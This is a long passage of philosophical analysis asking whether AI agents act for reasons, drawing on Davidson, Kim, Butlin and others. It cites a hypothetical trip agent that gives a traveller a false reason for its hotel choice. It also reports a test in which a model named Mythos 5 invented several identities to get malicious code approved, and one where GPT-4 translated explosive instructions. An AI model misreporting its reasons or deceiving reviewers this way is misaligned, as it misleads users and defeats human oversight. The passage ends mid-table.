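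Backup reasons make this harder. Fritts, who defends a related view, imagines going to an egg stall because she likes the person who runs it, while believing she is going to buy eggs for omelettes. If the seller had been away, it seems she would still have gone, for the omelettes, even though the seller was her actual reason for going. Fritts replies that if the seller's absence were the only change, she would have stayed at home, because something else would have to change before she would go for the omelettes. Capraru thinks a stronger example avoids this reply. A shopper goes out for cheap avocados and never thinks about the yoghurt he also needs. Without the discount, he might well have remembered the yoghurt and gone to the same shop for it.

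Sehon can ask what else the person would have done in other circumstances, as well as whether they would have gone. If the egg seller had moved to the cheese stall, Fritts's shopper would probably have gone there and bought cheese. In most ordinary cases, what the person would have done will differ enough from one possible reason to another to identify the actual one.

But in some cases they could run out. Suppose that either wish would have led the poisoner to choose the same poison and the same evening, and that each would have moved him to act if the other had disappeared. Davidson can still say that only one wish caused him to act, just as the mains can light a hospital while a backup generator stands ready. Sehon would apparently have to say that the man acted on both wishes, or that there is no fact about which one he acted on. That may be tolerable for such an unusual case, but the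 causal theory has a real advantage in being able to distinguish the motive that caused an action from one that was only a backup.

Capraru concedes that non-causal philosophers have met Davidson's original challenge, but raises a different one. People very often do what they have reason to do, which looks like an enormous coincidence if their reasons have no influence on what they do. George Wilson, another non-causalist, treats it as a fundamental fact about agency that someone with no objective will not even try to act. Capraru answers that people's rationality comes and goes depending on factors we can identify. For example, someone short of sleep might eat a whole pie meant for his guests, then eat sensibly the next day after sleeping well.

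This argument is convincing, but it supports less than Davidson wanted. Capraru separates the claim that reasons cause actions from the claim that a reason is the one a person acted on because it caused the action. Wilson seems to have allowed that the first claim might be true. Capraru replies that anyone who accepts only the first claim must explain why the reason a person acted on is always also a cause, if something other than causation makes it the reason they acted on.

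The first claim is hardly in doubt for the trip agent, because the request guides every step. Suppose that moving the trip by a day offered both a cheaper fare and a flight that landed before the last train. Engineers could restore the agent's record and rerun it many times, first with a later last train and then with the cheap fare restored on the original day. If the later train made no difference but the agent kept the original date when the cheap fare was restored, it probably moved the trip to save money. A causalist would say that the engineers had found which piece of information caused the move, while Sehon could say that they had found its purpose. They would disagree about the agent's reason only if the reruns could not settle it, and then a causalist could still look inside the network.

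### Does the causal theory leave the agent out?

Some critics object that, on the causal theory, a wish and a belief cause a movement and nobody acts. Philosophers call this the problem of the *disappearing agent*. David Velleman described a man who meets an old friend to settle a small difference, loses his temper and ends the friendship. He later realises that he had been nursing grievances and had resolved, without noticing, to break with his friend. The resolution caused his words and made sense of them, but he may feel that it was his resentment speaking, not him. Velleman concluded that the causal theory describes only defective action. He proposed adding a motive that an agent cannot disown in this way, a desire to act in accordance with reasons.

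Jennifer Hornsby's objection is more fundamental, because she does not think adding another motive could help. In her view, a person's doing something is not one of the events in a causal chain, so an account that mentions only events causing other events will always leave it out.

Davidson had already asked why having a cause should turn an action into something that merely happens to a helpless victim, when the causes include the person's own reasons. Alfred Mele replies to Velleman that someone who acts on a motive he rejects still takes part in the action, though in a defective way. Mele adds that no desire could play the part of the agent, since agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. This is a good answer to Velleman, whose example is more about whether a motive is the person's own than about whether there is an agent. It doesn't answer Hornsby, who would raise the same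 objection even if the man had broken with his friend wholeheartedly.

*What does it mean to be an agent?* (Naidoo, 2023) applies the complaint to artificial intelligence, drawing heavily on the philosopher of biology Denis Walsh. Naidoo thinks that treating actions as the outputs of inner states turns the agent into an object that forces push around. On this view, inner causes explain how an action came about, but only the goal explains why it was appropriate. This is close to List's argument that we can know an AI system's algorithms and still not understand why it acted.

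For Naidoo, a step is appropriate if it is *conducive* to the goal, meaning that it would reliably bring the goal about in a range of circumstances. A step can cause a result without being conducive to it. In an example Naidoo takes from Aristotle, a man goes to the market on other business, happens to meet someone who owes him money, and collects it. If the debtor had been at the harbour, the man would still have gone to the market and missed him, whereas a man who had set out to collect the debt would have gone to the harbour.

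Naidoo concludes that a system can be an agent even if somebody else created it. On this view, agency depends on how the system itself pursues goals, and Naidoo would grade systems by the range of responses they can use to do so. This removes one reason for denying that the trip agent is an agent, but it does not give the trip agent a goal with an independent origin.

Naidoo has probably not shown that goals explain actions without causing them. Conduciveness excludes the gunman, because firing a mile wide is not a reliable way to kill anyone. But it does not by itself exclude the climber, because loosening one's grip is a very reliable way to drop a man. To exclude him, Naidoo needs a further condition, that the system would have done something else if that had served the goal better. The causalist needs the same condition to explain the phrase "in the right way".

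Naidoo also borrows James Woodward's account of causation, on which, roughly, one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. By that standard, having a goal is a cause of what an agent does, because replacing "Lisbon" with "Porto" changes the agent's actions. Knowing how the agent arrived at a date is still different from knowing why the date was suitable.

### Reasons why a robot acts, and reasons for which it acts

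Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why someone does something from the reasons for which they do it. If Sandis misses a lecture because he overslept, his oversleeping is a reason why he missed it, but not a reason *for* which he missed it. If he goes to the doctor because he constantly oversleeps, his oversleeping is a reason for which he acts. A robot's programming and surroundings always provide reasons why it behaves as it does. Sandis calls these structuring and triggering causes, terms associated with Fred Dretske. He asks whether a robot can also act in the light of considerations that it takes to favour what it is doing.

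Suppose the trip agent picks a hotel because it came first in the search results, but tells the traveller that it chose it for the free breakfast. The hotel's place in the list is a reason why the agent picked it, but nothing suggests that the agent counted this in the hotel's favour. The breakfast would be a reason for which the agent acted only if it had influenced the choice. Engineers could test this by shuffling the list and removing the breakfast to see whether the choice changes. What the agent says about its reasons is therefore weak evidence, but people's reports are unreliable too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1977 review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson of experiments in which people gave reasons they could not have acted on, though few would conclude from this that people never act for reasons.

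*Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001) argues that agents perform some purposive actions without being aware of reasons for them, and others because they are aware of such reasons. There is a good case that the trip agent can act in the first way, but it is harder to say whether it can act in the second. It can write that the fare is over budget and that the next day would be better, and then act on what it has written. Some philosophers would accept this as treating the fare as a reason to change the day, and others would say that the agent has only produced a sentence that affects its later output.

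*How Are Robots' Reasons for Action Grounded?* argues for a stricter condition: a series of "why?" questions must end in something that justifies itself immediately, and only conscious feeling can do this. The reasons of a robot without consciousness would then rest on the feelings of its programmers or users. If we ask the trip agent Anscombe's "why?", the answers do lead from the new date to the budget, and from the budget to a traveller who would rather not spend more. But the traveller's own answers may end with "I just want to go", and Davidson allowed that people can act intentionally for no reason beyond wanting to. So the argument excludes the trip agent only if wanting something requires feeling.

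That requirement doesn't depend on whether reasons are causes. A philosopher who rejects the causal theory for Sehon's view still has to apply Sehon's three considerations to the machine. The trip agent acts in ways suited to its budget and would have acted differently with a different one. If it fails Sehon's test, that is because staying under 900 euros is of no value to it, which is a question about stake. The causal theory doesn't settle the matter either, since it applies only to things that have the right attitudes. Davidson, its most influential defender, thought those attitudes require language and so denied them to all animals except humans. Naidoo, who denies that goals explain in the way causes do, is willing to count a machine as an agent even though people built it.

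## Can a reason make a difference in a physical system?

Davidson's view that reasons are causes leaves a puzzle about the trip agent. If electrical events in its servers were enough to produce every step it took, it is hard to see what the 900-euro budget contributed. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's *exclusion argument* raises the same puzzle about people.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Suppose a woman reaches for a cup because she intends to drink. Kim's argument has four premises:

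1. Her intention depends on her brain in such a way that it could not be different unless something physical were different.
2. Her intention is not identical to the brain state it depends on, because a slightly different brain state could have realised the same intention.
3. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Some state of her brain is therefore enough to make her arm move, and presumably it is the state that realises her intention.
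4. If a state is sufficient for an effect, nothing distinct that depends on that state also causes the effect.

Together these premises imply that her intention does not cause her arm to move. Philosophers call the last premise the *exclusion principle*. It seems plausible because her movement would otherwise have two sufficient causes, like a death from two bullets that were each fatal on their own. Some events do have two sufficient causes, but it would be strange if every action did.

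The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes Kim's argument as the leading objection to nonreductive physicalism, the view that minds depend on physical states without being identical to them. Kim did not want people to conclude that intentions do nothing. He thought they should reject the second premise instead.

### Causes that make a difference

The best-known reply is to reject the exclusion principle instead. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets and pecks at a scarlet one. As *Proportionality* (2021) explains, Yablo thought that the target's being red, not its being scarlet, caused her to peck, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red. But its being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, and its redness depended on its being scarlet. The exclusion principle therefore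 implies that the redness did not cause the peck, which seems wrong. Yablo held that a cause must be *proportional* to its effect, neither more specific nor more general than the effect requires.

Woodward, whose interventionist account of causation Naidoo borrows, applied the idea to an experiment by Richard Andersen and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology. They recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing give the same average. If a few neurons had fired a moment later, the monkey would presumably have had the same intention and reached for the same target.

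List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), used this to define precisely the difference-making that List requires for causal control. The effect must be present in every relevantly similar situation where the cause is present, and absent in every such situation where the cause is absent.

In their example, a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient who took exactly 150 mg has recovered. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. "A dose of exactly 150 mg" is too specific to be the cause, because 200 mg would also have cured him, and "a dose above 50 mg" is too general, because 100 mg would not have.

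### A robot with 2,000 memory states

Suppose a delivery robot can have the goal of delivering to A or to B, and its memory can store each goal in any of 1,000 exact states. This morning its memory is in state 417, one of the states that store the goal of delivering to A, and the robot drives to A.

If an engineer switches the robot's memory to any of the other 999 A-states, it still takes the same route. If she switches it to any of the 1,000 B-states, the robot drives to B. The goal of delivering to A therefore meets both conditions, because the robot takes the route to A whenever it has that goal and never otherwise. State 417 meets only the condition about presence. It is sufficient for the route, but the robot could have been in state 418 instead and still driven to A. On this account, the goal caused the route, rather than the exact memory state.

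Suppose instead that a fault makes the robot's horn sound only in state 417. The exact state then makes the difference to the noise and the goal does not, since the robot could have had the same goal and stayed silent. List and Menzies show that in some systems both levels can count as causes. We therefore have to find out how a particular system works before we can say whether a goal makes a difference in it.

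The robot in the example need not be alive, conscious or unpredictable, and List and Menzies assume that causation is deterministic. The result can therefore help decide whether a machine's goals can be causes, but it also applies to very simple devices. A thermostat's dial can point to 20 degrees in many slightly different positions, and the heating responds to the setting rather than the exact position.

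### What Kim can still answer

Kim understood causation as production, in which a cause brings about its effect. He thought this was a stronger relation than the effect depending on the cause. In the robot, the electrical charges that make up state 417 drive the motors. Describing those charges as "the goal of delivering to A" doesn't add to what drives the motors.

List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained clearly what production is. If it only means that the cause guarantees the effect, it isn't enough for causation. A man who takes a contraceptive pill is guaranteed not to become pregnant, but not because of the pill. This is a good objection to treating sufficiency as causation, but I doubt it would persuade Kim, who could say that production also requires a physical process leading from cause to effect. No such process leads from the pill to the man's not being pregnant, but one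 does lead from state 417 to the motors.

The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* identifies a related gap. Kim can grant that state 417 is not a difference-maker and still insist that, because it is sufficient, it leaves the goal no causal role. A defender of the goal then has to accept that a sufficient physical state and a goal both account for the route. That seems less strange than the case of the two bullets, because the bullets came from separate guns and either could have missed, while state 417 is just how the robot was storing its goal that morning.

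Kim could also say that the goal is nothing more than being in one of the thousand A-states, and is therefore a physical cause. If so, nonreductive physicalism is wrong, but someone who only wants to know whether the robot's goal affects its route could accept that.

One difficulty for proportionality is that Sophie might also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. "A red target, or food, or a tickle, or stimulation" then fits her pecking better than "a red target" does, although nobody would call that list the cause. Similarly, the robot would go to A if someone steered it there by remote control. One solution is to prefer causes that correspond to natural categories. Another is to consider only situations in which nobody feeds the pigeon or steers the robot, but then somebody has to decide which situations are relevant. On Woodward's later,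 more modest view, proportionality permits us to explain the route by the goal but doesn't require us to, which is enough for the robot example.

Whichever side is right, the argument gives no reason to treat people and robots differently. Kim's premises were about human intentions and brains, so if they rule out any causal role for the robot's goal, they also rule it out for the woman's intention to drink.

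### Does the agent do anything?

A goal inside the robot may be a cause without the robot itself being one. In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) ask what it would take for a whole organism to cause what it does. They describe three threats to this idea. *Vertical reduction* is the claim that only the smallest physical parts cause anything, as in Kim's argument. *Horizontal reduction* attributes what the organism does to a component, such as a brain circuit or a particular belief, rather than to the whole. *External determinism* holds that the organism's surroundings determine what it does.

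They propose eight criteria that together would defeat all three. They take their examples from living things but say other systems could meet the criteria. The last column of the table shows how the criteria apply to the trip agent.

| Criterion | What it requires | Main threat it answers | The trip agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A boundary and a use of energy that keep the system distinct from its surroundings | External determinism | Weak: its servers have casings and use power, but it maintains no boundary |
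| Persistence | Lasting through time, which organisms do by renewing themselves | Horizontal reduction | Partial: its files last, but passively |
| Endogenous activity | Activity that begins within the system | External determinism | Partial: it needs a request, then works alone |
| Holistic integration | Parts that constantly influence one another | Horizontal reduction | Partial and disputed |
| Low-level indeterminacy | Physics that does not fix the system's next state | Vertical reduction | Present in its chips, but engineers suppress the effects |
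| Multiple realisability | Effects that depend on a pattern, not on its exact physical form | Vertical reduction | Strong |
| Historicity | A past that explains why the system's states mean something to it | Vertical reduction | Partial: training shaped its responses |
| Agent-level normativity | Outcomes that are good or bad for the whole system | Horizontal reduction | Weak |

The trip agent does best on multiple realisability. It would look for much the same fares whether the traveller wrote "under 900 euros" or "no more than 899", and however the servers physically stored the phrase.

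The trip agent also has some activity of its own. Potter and Mitchell stress that the brain is never idle, and cite research in which a task added only 1–2% to the background activity of the relevant areas. A language model computes nothing between turns. But Potter and Mitchell also stress that organisms look for information their surroundings have not supplied, as the trip agent does when it decides to check another airline.

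Integration is harder to judge. A biologist might trace a bacterium's swimming to a chain of molecules running from its receptors to its flagella, the filaments that propel it. Potter and Mitchell answer that the cell's metabolic state keeps altering how the chain works, so the chain alone does not determine the behaviour. In the trip agent's network, each part of the request can affect how the model treats every later part, which is a kind of integration. Whether it is the right kind depends on how important feedback between the parts is.

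The bacterium and the trip agent differ most in normativity, or whether things can be good or bad for them. On Potter and Mitchell's account, sugar means something good to a bacterium because swimming towards it helped its ancestors survive as whole cells. Training can explain why the trip agent responds to a budget as it does, but it isn't obvious what the whole is that an expensive fare would be bad for. It might be the model, the surrounding program or the company that runs them, but only the company loses anything when the fare is expensive.

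### Is indeterminacy needed?

Potter and Mitchell describe all eight criteria as necessary but also treat them as matters of degree, so an agent must meet each one to some degree, though they set no minimum. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, defends the use of degrees by comparing someone who steals bread because it is the only way to feed a family with someone who steals it for fun. Both choose to steal, but the first has less control over the situation.

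Low-level indeterminacy is not easily treated as a matter of degree. A bacterium can integrate its signals to a greater or lesser extent, whereas the laws of physics either fix what happens next or they don't. The amount of randomness that affects a system's behaviour can vary, however. A language model often chooses at random between likely next words, but the computer usually generates its random numbers by a fixed calculation, so the same starting number gives the same choices.

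I don't think indeterminacy is needed for a goal to make a difference. Potter and Mitchell argue that quantum mechanics gives only the probabilities of what will happen next, which leaves room for higher-level causes. But the delivery robot's goal determined its route even if its chip was deterministic. Potter and Mitchell's argument from multiple realisability is much like List and Menzies's, and it also works without randomness. Randomness wouldn't answer Kim's objection either, because he could say that the robot's physical state fixes the probability of every route, so the goal still adds nothing.

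Indeterminacy matters more to the separate question of whether an agent with exactly the same past could have done something else. In his thesis, Potter argues that people have more than one physically possible action open to them. Someone could agree with him and still accept that a deterministic robot goes to A because of its goal.

### What was the outcome for?

Knowing that a goal affects a system's behaviour doesn't tell us which results of a particular choice the system was aiming at. Moving the trip by a day may have saved money and also produced a hotel room with a view of the river. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a definition that separates intended results from side effects. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action at least as good for the agent:

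expected score of the chosen action ≤ expected score of the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

Suppose the trip agent gives a plan 10 points if it costs less than 900 euros and subtracts 1 point if the dates change. On the original dates, the trip would cost 940 euros and score 0. A day later, it costs 860 euros and scores 9, so the agent moves it. To test whether staying within budget was a reason for the move, we imagine that the trip was guaranteed to cost less than 900 euros on the original dates too. It would then score 10, and the agent would have had no reason to move it, so the agent intended to stay within budget. If we instead guarantee the river view on the original dates, that plan still scores 0 and the agent would still move the trip, so the view was a side effect.

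Sometimes no single outcome is enough to explain a choice. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and would have kept her money if giving had brought only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed whichever option she chose, would make the alternative as good as her actual choice. All three benefits belong to that set, but the charity's newsletter, which she also receives, does not.

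Davidson's poisoner wanted both to spare Charles pain and to have him out of the way. If each wish was strong enough on its own to make him kill Charles, guaranteeing one outcome would still leave him a reason to do it. Only guaranteeing both would remove his reason, so the definition implies that he intended both. It cannot represent Davidson's idea that only one of the wishes actually moved him to act.

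We usually don't know how a system scores its options, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. In this version, an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always makes the best choice, however its circumstances change, and changes its behaviour only to get a better score.

The behavioural test has been tried on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, it had been trying to get the user medical help. In another trial, GPT-4 was told to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting once the user said "banana" but continued if the user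 said "apple".

A third test went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means the model had wanted the user to learn how to make a bomb. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4. An experimenter studying the trip agent could partly avoid this problem by lowering the fare on the airline's website instead of telling the agent that the trip will be cheap.

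Thermostats also pass this test. If a log fire is guaranteed to keep the room at 20 degrees, the thermostat leaves the heating off. In their work on agency and causation, MacDermott, Fox, Ward and colleagues accept such cases because they think agency comes in degrees, and that people have more of it than fish, and fish more than thermostats. They say only that goal-directed agents act *as if* they had preferences.

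### Similar behaviour, different wiring

None of these tests measures how a system's parts affect one another. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, argues that this matters more than behaviour. An *animat* is a simulated creature. The animats in this study had artificial brains made of two sensors, two motors and up to four elements between them, each either on or off. Blocks fell one at a time, and the animats had to catch those of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. A computer bred the best performers, with random mutations, for 60,000 generations.

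Albantakis ran the simulation with 50 separate populations, and 13 of them evolved animats that never made a mistake. In about half of the 13, some elements sent signals back to one another, while in the others signals ran only forwards, from the sensors to the motors. An observer who described a perfect animat of either sort as trying to catch the small blocks would correctly predict which blocks it caught.

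Albantakis nevertheless thinks they differ in an important way. She uses *integrated information theory*, a controversial theory of consciousness associated with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. It assigns a system a number, Φ (phi), which is roughly the information lost when one divides the system where the division does least damage. If signals run only forwards, at least one part is unaffected by the rest, and Φ is zero. If the inner elements affect each other, Φ is above zero for the group they form. Albantakis concludes that this group is a single entity with its own causal boundary, while the forward-only brain is a series of switches that an observer chooses to treat as one thing.

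She claims that a system must be integrated before anything can be a goal for it, which excludes the forward-only animats, however well they perform. She does not claim that the integrated animats have goals of their own. They have at most three mechanisms inside that boundary, and she thinks intrinsic goals would need enormously more.

How convincing this is depends largely on integrated information theory. Checking the wiring can confirm that one brain contains feedback. But without the theory, it does not follow that feedback creates an entity for which things could matter, or that its absence rules one out. Albantakis says that a large enough system without feedback could in principle perform any task, so watching a system's behavior could never settle the question.

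The theory would also give surprising results for the trip agent. When its language model produces a word, signals run forwards through the network, and the word returns as input to the next step. Taken as a whole, this loop looks like feedback, but Albantakis requires information to have a physical mechanism behind it, so whether the loop counts would depend on how the chips are wired. Moving the same program to different hardware could change whether there was an entity at all, even though the traveller would get the same bookings.

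Some evidence suggests that integration is useful. The animats evolved more integrated brains when given a harder set of blocks that required more memory, probably because feedback lets a brain do more with fewer elements. This may help explain why evolution produced integrated brains, but it doesn't show that goals require them.

### Organisms and machines

Causal efficacy does not separate organisms from machines. The robot's goal affects its route in the same sense that the monkey's intention affects its reach, and Kim's objection applies to both. Albantakis draws her boundary between two sorts of computer program, so even if she is right, it doesn't separate living things from machines.

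A bacterium's goals help to keep it in existence, which is not true of the trip agent's. Someone could reply that this gives an organism's goals a special kind of causal power, but the difference is in what a goal's effects do for the system, not in whether the goal has effects. On Potter and Mitchell's criteria, too, the bacterium's clearest advantages over the trip agent are that it maintains its own boundary, renews itself and can fare well or badly as a whole. A critic who denies that the trip agent could have goals of its own would do better to start from those differences than from the claim that its goals do nothing.

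## Can learning from consequences give a machine goals and reasons?

Kim's argument is about what makes an arm move at a particular moment. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that reasons instead explain why a system is arranged so that one event in it leads to another. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that learning can arrange a system this way because of what its inner states mean. Some machines also learn, so if he was right, their inner states might explain what they do much as beliefs explain what people do.

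### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske called the event that sets off a process its *triggering cause*. The *structuring cause* is whatever arranged the system so that this event has this effect. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine a house where the garage door opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The warmth bends a metal strip in the thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. A visitor who knew this would still wonder why anyone had wired the thermostat to the garage door. Perhaps the open door cools the house or lets the dog out, or perhaps somebody wired it that way as a joke.

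In Dretske's main example, a rat has a lever that delivers food only when a light is on. A state of the rat's brain already occurs whenever the light is on, so it *indicates* the light, as a wide tree ring indicates a year of strong growth. At first this state has no effect on the rat's paws. After the rat happens to press the lever a few times with the light on, the state begins to cause pressing. Learning, rather than an engineer, gives the state this role, and it does so because the state indicates the light. A state that indicated the temperature of the cage would not have come to cause pressing, since temperature makes no difference to the food.

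On Dretske's view, the state now has the function of indicating the light, so it represents the light and counts as a simple belief. Nerve impulses trigger each press, but the rat is wired to press because of what the state indicated. According to Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Dretske also accounted for desire, identifying a desire for food with the tendency to form such links when food follows.

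Ludwig objects that the state acquires its function only once it already causes pressing, so its meaning comes too late to explain why it came to cause pressing. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports another common complaint, that Dretske explains why a type of state causes a type of movement but not how meaning contributes to each single movement, which is what critics wanted to know. These are good objections to the claim that beliefs explain actions by their meaning. But learning can wire a system in a certain way because of the information its states carry, and that is enough to distinguish the rat from the thermostat, whose wiring depends on what an engineer knew.

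Ludwig also asks us to imagine someone who came into existence five minutes ago. If he opened a window, we would readily say that he wanted fresh air, even though he had never learned anything. This is a problem for any account on which having reasons depends on a system's past, including the one the philosopher Patrick Butlin developed for machines.

### How a program learns what an action is worth

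A program that learns by reinforcement tries to find the actions with the largest *discounted return*:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is usually between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

Suppose a game begins in a hall. The program can take a coin worth 2 points, which ends the game, or pick up a key worth nothing. The key opens a chest worth 10 points, which also ends the game. If γ is 0.9, the return from taking the coin is 2 and the return from picking up the key is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The program doesn't know this when it starts. It keeps an estimate, Q, of what each action is worth, and corrects the estimate every time it takes the action:

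new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best next Q − old Q)

The learning rate α (alpha) sets the size of the correction. Here, α is 0.5 and all the estimates start at 0. In the first game, the program picks up the key and gets no reward. The chest's estimate is still 0, so the key's estimate also stays at 0. The program then opens the chest, whose estimate rises to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. In the second game, it picks up the key again, and the key's estimate rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25.

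The key has never earned a point, but its estimate is already higher than the coin's can ever be. If the program keeps trying all the actions, the estimates will approach 10 for the chest, 9 for the key and 2 for the coin. This method is called Q-learning. DQN, a 2015 program, used a version of it to learn to play Atari video games at a human level, with the game score as its reward.

### Why would this give a program a goal?

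Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning gives rise to goals but *supervised learning*, in which a system learns from correct answers, does not. He begins with a case that he thinks Dretske's theory gets wrong. AlexNet is a program from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it received the correct label after each picture, and a procedure adjusted the network to bring its answer closer to that label. A pattern of activity in the network came to cause the answer "panda" because it occurred with pictures of pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions as well as the rat does, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal, only to have a function, as the heart does.

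Dretske would not have counted AlexNet as an agent either. In 1993 he wrote that artificial intelligence was impossible, because intelligence requires learning and nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's own *Explaining Behavior* mentions networks that learn.

Butlin argues that AlexNet's training was not sensitive to *instrumental value*, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet's output for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In the game, by contrast, picking up the key changes what the program can do next, and the program learns to pick it up because this leads to a better result. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it has learned to choose some of its outputs in this way. The learning must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function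 must be to improve results over a series of steps.

Butlin's argument that such a system has a goal starts from biology. Natural selection preserved hearts because they pump blood, so pumping blood is their function, and a heart that stops pumping is failing. Learning also preserves whatever has had the right effects. In AlexNet, it preserved connections between parts of the network, which gave those connections functions. Reinforcement learning does this too, but it also lets us explain why the whole system takes a series of actions. It takes them because they tend to bring more reward, so they can succeed or fail. This is what Butlin means by saying that the system has a goal. He doesn't mean that it has the goal in mind, as a person might.

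The proposal excludes some programs that people often call agents. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best doesn't count as one, because pulling one lever doesn't change what the others offer. A program that plans a route on a map its programmer supplied doesn't count either, because it has learned nothing.

The copying case is harder to accept. Suppose engineers record what DQN does in every situation, then train a second network to do the same by supervised learning. The two networks would play identically, but Butlin says that only DQN is an agent, because the copy's training was not sensitive to consequences. He also thinks that a perfect replica of a human adult that formed by chance in a swamp would not be an agent at first.

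Butlin appeals to history partly because neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning before it produces an output, so an account based on reasoning in the moment could not easily distinguish them. But they also differ in the effects of their outputs, since DQN's moves lead to high scores from many different positions, while AlexNet's labels don't move it toward any outcome. By that standard, the copy has the same goal as the original, and Ludwig's five-minute-old person can want fresh air. Butlin's account is therefore more convincing as an explanation of how a program can acquire a goal that nobody wrote into it than as a test of which programs have goals.

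### Searching forward

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, also claims that programs that use a model of their environment to search forward can act for reasons. A simple program of this kind learns one table of what each action leads to and another of how much reward each state brings. Before it acts, it works through the possible sequences of actions for a fixed number of steps and begins the best one.

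In the game, such a program would represent that the key leads to the chest and that the chest is worth 10. The Q-learner stores only the number 9 for picking up the key. Suppose someone empties the chest after both programs have learned the game. The program that searches forward takes the coin as soon as its table shows the chest is empty. The Q-learner, if it always chooses the action with the highest estimate, fetches the key five more times before the key's estimate falls below 2. Psychologists run similar tests on animals, for example by making a food unpleasant and seeing whether a rat still works for it.

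Butlin argues that programs of the first sort represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and act on the basis of those facts. For example, the fact that the key opens the chest counts in favour of picking it up, and the program picks it up because its model includes that fact. This is close to the ordinary idea of a motivating reason. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and treats the ability to model what one's actions would lead to as essential to agency, which would mean that the Q-learner is not an agent at all.

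A program can also learn to search forward without a built-in search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a program that had learned to push boxes onto targets by a method that does not involve building a model. Its network appeared to extend plans step by step from the boxes towards the targets. We may therefore have to look at what a system computes, as well as how people trained it, to find out whether it meets Butlin's condition.

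### Does this apply to language models?

In the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next word of existing texts. Its predictions don't affect what it reads next, so it cannot learn to choose a word to bring about a better result later. Butlin concludes that a model with only this training is not an agent, even if people use it to write long replies. It is a little like the copy of DQN, since it has learned to continue texts by people who were pursuing goals.

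Developers then train the model further by reinforcement. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* describes all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents that developers penalise for departing from what a purely predictive model would have written. Butlin thinks systems become agents gradually, as this kind of learning comes to explain more of what they do. How much of language models' behaviour it explains is disputed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) holds that their values come mostly from the people whose texts they learned from. If so, reinforcement may mainly select among tendencies the models already had. That alone would not stop it from producing goals, because natural selection also works on variations it did not create.

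It also matters what counts as the rewarded output. Suppose developers give a model one score for each complete reply. If each word counts as an output, the model can learn to write a sentence that sets up a better ending, because every word becomes part of its next input. If the whole reply counts as one output, it doesn't affect the next user's question, and the case looks more like the slot machines.

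Training a model to search the web removes this ambiguity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) explains that systems trained on examples of good searches are still imitating, whereas reinforcement learning lets a system take account of each search's long-term consequences. Like the key, a search brings no reward by itself, but it changes what the model reads before its next step and so can lead to a better answer.

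If the trip agent's model had this training, Butlin's argument would apply to its habit of checking a second airline. The training would give it a general goal, such as completing the tasks it receives, but the specific goal of arranging a trip to Lisbon would still come from the traveller.

### Dung's agency profile

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung thinks that describing how a system is an agent is more informative than asking only whether it is one. His account has five dimensions, and a system can do well on some and badly on others. The table applies them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in a cyber-security test recounted by Fourie. In that test, the model invented several identities to get malicious code approved. Dung does not discuss this model, so the last column is this report's application of his account to a single reported episode.

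| Dimension | Basic form | More demanding form | Mythos 5 in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks certain states in many situations | Calculates the value of actions from their outcomes | At least basic: it persisted towards one result |
| Autonomy | Starts acting without a prompt | Relies on learning and can develop new goals | Mixed: people set the task, but apparently not the subgoals |
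| Direct impact | Acts in a virtual world or under supervision | Changes the physical world without help | Limited: the code needed a maintainer's approval |
| Long-term planning | Has learned that some steps are useful for later ones | Makes coherent plans over long periods | Fairly strong: a false identity was useful only for later steps |
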